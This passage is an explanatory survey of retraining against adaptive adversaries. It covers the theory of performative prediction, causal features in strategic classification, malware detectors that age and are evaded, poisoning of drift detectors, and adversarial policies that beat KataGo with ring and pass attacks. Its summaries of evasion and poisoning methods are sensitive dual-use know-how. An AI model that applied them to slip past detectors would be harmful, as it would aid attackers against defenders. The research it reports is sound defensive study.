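A model is stable if it is already the best one for the data that results from using it. Retraining on that data returns the same model, so the firm can stop retraining.

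Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point under three conditions. The loss has to be smooth, so its slope changes gradually, and strongly convex, so it curves upwards at least a certain amount everywhere and has one clear minimum. The data also must not react too sharply to the model. They measure the reaction by the smallest ε for which:

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

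The distance on the left is the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining converges when ε < γ/β, where γ measures how strongly the loss curves and β measures how quickly its slope can change. Each round then shrinks the model's distance from the stable point by at least a fixed proportion. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any one of the three conditions fails. Retraining might still converge in that case.

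A model that predicts a single number shows why the size of the reaction matters. Suppose the data have a mean of 10 + eθ, where θ is the model's last prediction and e is the size of the reaction, and each retraining sets the prediction to the current mean. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the theorem requires e to be between −1 and 1. The table starts from a prediction of 0.

| Retraining | e = −0.5 | e = −1 | e = −1.2 |
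|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 0 | −4.88 |
| 5 | 6.88 | 10 | 15.86 |
| Eventually | Settles near 6.67 | Alternates between 10 and 0 | Swings ever more widely |

All three cases have a stable point at 10/(1 − e), which is 6.67, 5 and 4.55. Each retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from that point by e. When e is −0.5, the prediction lands on the other side of the stable point but only half as far away. When e is −1, the distance stays the same, much like the added-words contest, where the filter's utility alternated between two values. When e is −1.2, the distance grows by a fifth every time. The model overshoots because it treats the data its predecessor produced as if the update would not change it.

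Smaller updates can help. Perdomo and colleagues also study a method that takes only one step towards the new best model. If the model with e = −1.2 moves halfway to the current mean each time, its predictions settle, going from 5 to 4.5 to 4.55. A firm that trains on old and new data together also makes smaller changes, which slows its response to new kinds of fraud.

### What the example leaves out

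The stable prediction is also the best one in the example, but not in general. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one condition, the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ, and the forecast is ½ + θ. In the other, the probability is ½ − μ − εθ, and the forecast is ½ − θ. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), while the value with the lowest squared error is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are 0.222 and 0.25. The better forecast is more extreme because it makes the coin more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best models are close under conditions similar to those for convergence.

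If spammers and a filter reached a stable point, retraining would no longer change anything, but the filter might still miss the same large share of spam every month. Few users would say that such a filter had kept up.

The example and the theory both assume that people always respond to the same model in the same way, so that deploying it at two different times produces the same data. Criminals who have learned a new method will respond differently to an old model, so both the 10 and the e in the example could change. Retraining may settle between new methods if they appear far enough apart, which is close to what Brynjolfsson and Mitchell claim for spam. If new methods appear faster than that, each retraining moves the model towards a stable point that no longer exists.

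Real responses can also be abrupt. If a shop slightly lowers its limit for automatic acceptance, a whole group of thieves might leave for another shop because the remaining profit no longer covers their costs. The third condition rules out cases like this, where a small change in the model produces a large change in the data. The model in the example also receives the exact mean after every round, while a bank receives late and incomplete labels.

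*When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured what retraining requires, using real spam data with simulated manipulation. As manipulation became more frequent, the computing time and the number of altered spam examples needed for each update both rose quickly. The paper proposes a model that reads a table of labelled examples along with each new case, so it can adapt without changing its parameters. The table includes simulated examples of how people will respond. This avoids retraining, but the simulated responses still have to be accurate.

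### Features that cause the outcome

Studying makes a child a better student, but owning unread books does not. If a school could judge applicants only on things that improve their results, parents and children who tried to satisfy the rule would bring about the results it predicted.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, calling a feature causal if it directly affects the outcome and spurious if it predicts the outcome only because the feature and the outcome both depend on something hidden. In their loan example, income may directly affect whether someone repays, while education may predict repayment only because both reflect social background.

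Suppose a borrower repays if their income score plus luck is at least 50, where luck is between −5 and 5 and the lender can't see it. Borrowers with scores above 55 always repay and those below 45 never do, but the lender can't tell which of the others will repay. A lender who looks only at income and requires a score of 55 will at first refuse some borrowers who would have repaid. If an applicant with a score of 47 then earns enough to raise it to 55, they are certain to repay. Once everyone in the uncertain range has done this, the lender makes no mistakes. A lender who also rewards education may instead lead applicants to collect qualifications that don't improve their ability to repay.

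Góis and colleagues prove that a classifier using only causal features can reach zero error in this way, and that its error stays at zero if people become willing to spend more effort. The result requires that hidden factors, such as luck here, matter only within a limited range. It also requires that everyone in that range can improve enough to be sure of a good outcome and finds acceptance worth the effort.

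A weaker result holds when hidden factors matter everywhere. After people respond, the loss of the best causal classifier is bounded, while the loss of a classifier that also uses spurious features can be arbitrarily large. But the causal classifier leaves out some useful information, so it may do worse when few people respond. All the tests used simulated outcomes, although some took the observed features from real data.

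The zero-error result does not carry over to fraud, because a thief cannot make a payment with a stolen card legitimate by changing the amount. The weaker result is more relevant because it supports using evidence that stays connected to the outcome however people behave. In malware detection, the closest thing to such evidence is what a program does when it runs.

### How quickly malware detectors go out of date

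Most malware classifiers use static features, which a computer can read from a file without running it, such as the text it contains and the system functions it refers to. Malware authors can change many of these features without changing what the program does.

Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, measured how such a classifier ages. They used a public collection of Windows programs that records when each one first appeared. A model based on decision trees, trained on programs from September 2019 and earlier, started with an F1 score of 0.975. This score combines precision with recall, the share of malware that the model catches:

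F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A year later it had fallen to 0.91. Monthly retraining raised the year's average from 0.966 to 0.978 and slightly lowered the false-positive rate, so routine updates worked well here.

Saul and colleagues also tried to avoid updates by using programs' behaviour. They ran the programs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and had a large language model write detection rules based on what known malware did there. Of the 13,998 rules it wrote, they kept 8,648, discarding any that failed to run properly or that flagged a harmless program from the first month. Their full system takes a majority vote among these rules, the decision-tree model and the language model's own judgement. Its F1 score was 0.975 at both the start and the end of the year, without retraining. Checking the rules was important because the language model flagged 8.8%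 of harmless programs when it judged the sandbox reports directly.

This is good evidence that behaviour changes more slowly than static features. But all the malware predated the system, so nobody had written it to get past those rules.

Attempts to evade detection also contributed to the fall to 0.91. Saul and colleagues cite research that found malware developers often upload early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. Dated samples therefore include past attempts to evade other detectors. Testing on such samples can separate ordinary ageing from attacks on the detector being tested, but not from the effects of adversaries in general.

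### Updating compared with adversarial training

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems on the same detectors, using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. An app counted as malware if at least two scanners on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, flagged it, so the labels came from other detectors. When the threshold was raised to four scanners, the misclassification rate for 2022 malware fell from 63.8% to 46.9%, because the remaining malware was easier to recognise.

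To measure evasion, the researchers built an automated attacker that adds harmless code to malware without changing its behaviour, and learns which additions make a detector accept it. They tested it only on malware that every detector had originally caught. A black-box attacker trained against a separate detector and then had up to twenty attempts at each target. Across seven kinds of detector and three sets of features, it got 78.8% of the malware accepted, using 7.4 attempts on average. An attacker that chose its additions at random still succeeded 59.4% of the time, so much of the success came from weaknesses in the detectors rather than from skilful attacks.

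They then compared five ways of running a detector over three years. The static version was trained only once. The updated version used active learning, in which the defender labels only the most useful new examples. Each month, they obtained labels for the 400 apps the detector was least sure about and retrained it.

Adversarial training prepares a detector for evasion by including altered malware in its training data. The aim is to find the model with the lowest average loss when every malware sample has received the most damaging change available:

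min over models of the average of [max over allowed changes of the loss]

Colbaugh and colleagues designed their predictive spam filter with a similar objective, but it applied one shift to all messages. McFadden and colleagues trained a new attacker against the detector, added the successful disguises to the training data, retrained the detector, and repeated this fifteen times. The fourth version combined this initial hardening with ordinary monthly updates, and the fifth also included newly disguised malware in every update.

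The table gives each version's F1 score over time, multiplied by 100, and the share of malware that got past it after alteration.

| How the detector was run | Score over time | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
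| Adversarial training repeated in each update | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly updates nearly doubled the detector's score on new malware but made almost no difference against deliberate evasion, because the new labelled examples included recent malware but none that had been altered to beat this detector. Adversarial training almost completely stopped the attackers in this test but was little better than the static version at recognising new malware.

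Adversarial training followed by ordinary updates lost part of the protection, because updating on unaltered apps gradually undid the hardening. Repeating adversarial training within each update kept nearly all the benefit of both. This is encouraging for automated retraining, because once the procedure is in place, people only have to supply the labels.

The scores are low. A detector with an F1 score of 49 and equal precision and recall would miss about half the malware, and about half its alarms would be false. In a separate comparison, hardening also lowered the average F1 score in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8.

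Evasion became easier as the detector aged. Against an undefended detector, the black-box attacker succeeded with 70.0% of malware from the year the detector was trained, 78.7% from the following year, and 95.4% from three years later. Keeping a detector up to date may therefore make evasion somewhat harder, but updating alone is not nearly enough to prevent it.

### Attackers who gain new methods

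The attackers in the five-way comparison had learned to evade an early version of the detector and did not learn again after it changed. In another test, white-box attackers worked directly on hardened detectors. The kind of attacker used in the training succeeded 9.9% of the time, and a different kind succeeded 16.3% of the time. These rates are low, but much higher than the 0.1% in the table. The two tests differed in other ways too, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much attackers gain by adapting.

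Attackers did far better when they gained new methods. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using only half of the available code additions. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 91.3% when the attacker could also use the other half.

This is the malware version of a change in D(θ). The detector had learned to resist a known set of changes, and it lost most of that resistance once the set grew. McFadden and colleagues conclude that defenders have to keep adding new attack methods to adversarial training, much as they keep adding new malware to ordinary training. Somebody has to discover those methods first, which supports Li's view that people must keep redesigning such systems, although some of the redesign may amount to adding entries to a list.

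The result also shows that malware in general changes slowly enough for monthly retraining on 400 new labels to help a great deal. But an attacker who needs about seven attempts to disguise a program can finish well before the next update. The outcome of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's comparison of speeds therefore depends on whether the detector faces gradual drift or a deliberate attack.

Protection against one attack may also be useless against another. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a Windows malware detector designed for drift over five monthly updates. The detector learns to represent older, well-labelled programs and newer, mostly unlabelled ones in a similar way, so it needs few new labels. An attack that changed the numbers describing a program succeeded every time, while one that altered working programs succeeded 13% of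 the time.

The first figure exaggerates the practical danger, because the changed numbers may not describe a program that could run, just as some attacks on fraud detectors produced impossible payments. Adversarial training cut the two rates to as low as 3.2% and 5.1%, but training against either attack gave no protection against the other.

Disguising only the recent malware in the training data lowered the success rate of the attack on working programs to 5.1%. Disguising the older malware as well lowered it to 3.2%, but the detector then caught 32–44% less malware and training took 76.8 times as long.

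### Attacking the drift detector as well

Some defenders use a second model, called a drift detector, to find programs that differ from the training data. Analysts can then check those programs by hand and label them for retraining. An attacker has to evade both the malware classifier and the drift detector.

In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) warned that making a classifier harder to evade can make this second check less useful. If the classifier accepts only inputs very similar to legitimate ones, any attack that gets through will closely resemble them. The defender will then struggle to notice the attack or to separate attacks from legitimate inputs when retraining. A simpler classifier is easier to evade, but successful attacks are more likely to stand out. They proposed hiding the importance of some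 features from attackers, so that defenders could still detect attacks and recover from them.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks against the classifier and the drift detector together. The attacker knew 10% of the training data and used it to build substitute models to practise on. Analysts inspected the 500 most unusual programs in a month, which was 8% of the programs in the Windows collection and 12% of those in the Android one. An attack succeeded only if the classifier accepted the malware and the drift detector left it out of the 500.

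Larger changes to malware generally worked better against the classifier alone, and the largest evaded it in up to 100% of cases on Windows and 98.9% on Android. When the classifier was combined with a drift detector called CADE, larger changes could succeed less often. CADE places similar programs close together and looks for programs that are far from both the harmless and malicious groups. It could therefore detect a heavily altered program that the classifier labeled harmless, because the program didn't resemble any harmless program in CADE's training data.

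Poisoning the retraining data could also backfire. The attacker added altered harmless programs, correctly labeled, so that the classifier would learn to associate the alteration with harmless software, but adding more of them sometimes lowered the combined success rate. To separate these similar programs from one another, CADE moved them away from the rest of the harmless group.

The benefit depended on the drift detector. Another detector, Transcendent, measures how far a program lies from the boundary between the two classes, so it treats a program pushed deep into the harmless side as normal. Attacks on a version of Transcendent built on an ordinary classifier succeeded much more often. Yang and colleagues also designed each alteration against a single substitute model. An attacker who planned for the classifier and the drift detector together might avoid the changes that exposed these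 attacks.

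## Superhuman Go programs and the opponents trained to beat them

Banks and mail providers learn from late, incomplete and sometimes false labels, so it is hard to tell how many of their errors come from poor data and how many from the opponent. The board game Go has an opponent but none of these data problems.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. A program can see the whole board, fixed rules define its legal moves, and a count at the end determines the winner. It can also play millions of games against itself and get the correct result of each. Go therefore meets Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's criteria about as well as any task could. If defining a task well were enough, a superhuman Go program should be reliable against any opponent, and certainly against a weak one.

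*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons to expect this: the best programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs already train against an opponent.

### Training an attacker against a frozen program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. David Wu released KataGo as a free program in 2019. Its neural network takes in a board position, rates each possible move and estimates who will win. KataGo uses these ratings and estimates to search through possible continuations. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo's play stronger but slower. KataGo learned by playing against itself and training its network to predict the moves that the search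 preferred and the winner of each game.

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in a similar way, but had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It couldn't see the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could submit any position and receive the output, which it used to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained attacker would have lost every game to the full program, the researchers started it against an older, weaker version and moved it to newer versions and deeper searches as its win rate rose.

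The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on the official count, and won 99.9% of games. Training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games that followed. They trained another attacker against the patched version, and it found a completely different weakness.

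In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker sets up a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it usually plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often stays that high until one move before the capture.

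The table shows how often this attacker, using 600 visits a move, beat KataGo without the passing patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary played only 50 games against KataGo at that setting, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helped KataGo but didn't solve the problem. When the researchers gave it 1 billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, it still chose a losing move every time.

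### A winning pattern that people could learn

The attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and the KGS Go server ranked it around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over a month of games against the public. It planned its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped it much.

The results form a loop like rock-paper-scissors, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Earlier research had suggested that such loops become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

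A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to use the ring pattern without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, and beat it even after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose, even to a program. The expert also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

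The attacking program did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, whereas a person could adapt the pattern to a new opponent. Even these few wins are remarkable for a program that loses to beginners.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

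### Defences and newly trained attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began a mild form of adversarial training, starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions partway through a ring attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using ring attacks.

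Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and found two attacks that beat the December 2023 version. One again used rings. The other got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from capturing in return. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched further.

KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

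They also tried a more intensive defence, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each of nine rounds, they trained the program partly against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program. The final program nearly always beat the earlier attackers, but the attacker trained against it in the last round won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Another attacker, trained separately, won 81% at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks much harder. It also seems to have weakened the program's ordinary play, since the 2022 version won 66% of games against the final program when both used 4,096 visits.

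For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. Its developer suspected that it had learned a local way of judging whether stones were safe, which failed on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues estimate that their program played at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits. A new ring attacker still won 78% of games against it when it used 65,536 visits.

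The next table gives results for the most successful ring attackers trained against each program. The last column compares the computing used to train each attacker, including its earlier versions, with the computing used to train its target.

| Target | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before adversarial training | 97% | – | 10% |
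| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | – | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer program had little training and its attacker's total includes all the training for the original attack. The extra training against the transformer took about 410 GPU-days (one day's work by one graphics processor), compared with 563 to train the transformer itself.

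The attack on the May 2024 version of KataGo also took little compute because it started from an already trained attacker. Training one from scratch would have taken about 3,700 GPU-days, but adapting the existing one took 293, less than 1% of the 41,500 used to train KataGo.

### KataGo since 2024

Research in 2025 gave some support to the developer's suspicion about the network. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers and tested the resulting network on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. The mixed design cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24% and was stronger in ordinary play. This is encouraging, but it measures resistance to an existing attack. KataGo had also learned to beat existing attackers, and then lost to new ones.

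KataGo moved to transformers in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis at almost the same speed, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but gives no figures and does not mention ring attacks. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to the transformer networks. Their own transformer's losses suggest that the new design may also be vulnerable, although theirs was a much weaker program with far less training.

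### Average strength and worst-case strength

One explanation for these results is that playing well on average and being hard to exploit are different properties. If W(o) is a program's chance of beating opponent o, then:

average strength = the mean of W(o) over the opponents it usually meets

worst-case strength = the lowest W(o) over every opponent an attacker could train

Suppose a program beats ordinary opponents 99.9% of the time but beats a ring attacker only 3% of the time. If one game in 10,000 is against the ring attacker, the program's average win rate is 99.89% instead of 99.90%. A developer who watched only the average would hardly notice the weakness and have little reason to correct it.

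In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's actual training covers only a tiny part of the game because both sides share the same network and therefore the same blind spots. If neither side builds rings or knows how to attack them, the practice games will rarely show that rings are dangerous. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration in this way.

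The variety of attacks supports this explanation. Training KataGo for longer made it stronger on average, yet attackers found new versions of the ring, and the passing and gift attacks did not use rings. Tseng and colleagues also propose testing whether a program makes losing mistakes that an ordinary human player would avoid, a test that does not depend on any one pattern. All the defended programs failed it. An amateur could escape every ring attack by capturing the stones inside, and the gift attack by not giving the stones away.

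### The case for a flaw that training can remove

The same results could also be evidence of a particular flaw that better training will eventually remove. Most of the successful attacks were rings, and people see only minor differences between them. Wang and colleagues found that the clearest differences in KataGo's response to a ring appeared in a few channels of one layer of its network, and that adversarial training changed those same channels. One might expect this if the network lacked a single concept.

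Go programs have also had narrower weaknesses that developers could target. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website presenting games from this research, describes a complicated opening that past programs handled badly. KataGo's developers trained it on hand-made positions to fix this. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer program without those positions, and the weakness seems to have reappeared.

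Defending against any one attack also took relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust, if researchers can find ways to produce them with less computing. They also suggest training methods that look for a strategy no opponent can exploit. Such methods have worked in poker and the board game Stratego, but nobody had shown that they could protect a top Go program.

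The evidence up to May 2024 favours the view that average and worst-case strength are separate. If KataGo had merely lacked examples of rings, more than a year of training on them should have taught it to handle a ring with a slightly different shape, and it did not. However, ring positions made up well under 1% of its practice games, and the more intensive defence lasted only nine rounds, so much larger and more varied training could still succeed.

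The amount of computing needed to train a new attack would be a good measure of that success. An attacker could win about half the games by training an equally strong program in the ordinary way, so a 50% win rate never has to take more computing than the defender used. A robust program would force the attacker to use nearly that much. Against the May 2024 version of KataGo, the attacker used 9% of the defender's computing and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

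### Free trials and a fixed target

Fraudsters rarely get conditions as good as these. The Go attacker could lose any number of practice games to the frozen copy, and each loss used only computing time. A thief who tests a bank's detector may lose a stolen card with each refusal. If a card costs £10 and a successful theft brings in £150, the thief needs to succeed at least 6.7% of the time to break even. The thief would lose money at the 6.1% success rate that the Go attacker achieved against Leela Zero.

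The bank can also change its model while the thief is still learning. KataGo's developer did this in February 2024, and the existing attacks almost stopped working within three months. But an attacker can sometimes keep up with the changes, as one of Tseng and colleagues' ring attackers did when they trained it on a series of KataGo versions released between August and December 2023. Those updates were not a response to that attacker, so they resemble a bank's routine retraining more than a reaction to a new fraud. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

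In other ways, the bank is worse off than KataGo's developer. The developer knows immediately when KataGo loses and can replay the game to find the mistake, while a bank learns which transactions were fraudulent late or not at all. The Go attacker also has to keep playing Go, but a thief can switch from card fraud to scamming customers by phone.

Banks can defend against fraud by changing the rules of payment, as they did with chips and passcodes, but KataGo's developer cannot forbid an opponent to make legal moves. The nearest equivalent in Go was a ban on KataGo passing early, which completely stopped one attack but made KataGo play on in games it had clearly won or lost. No such restriction on KataGo's own moves has stopped the ring attack.
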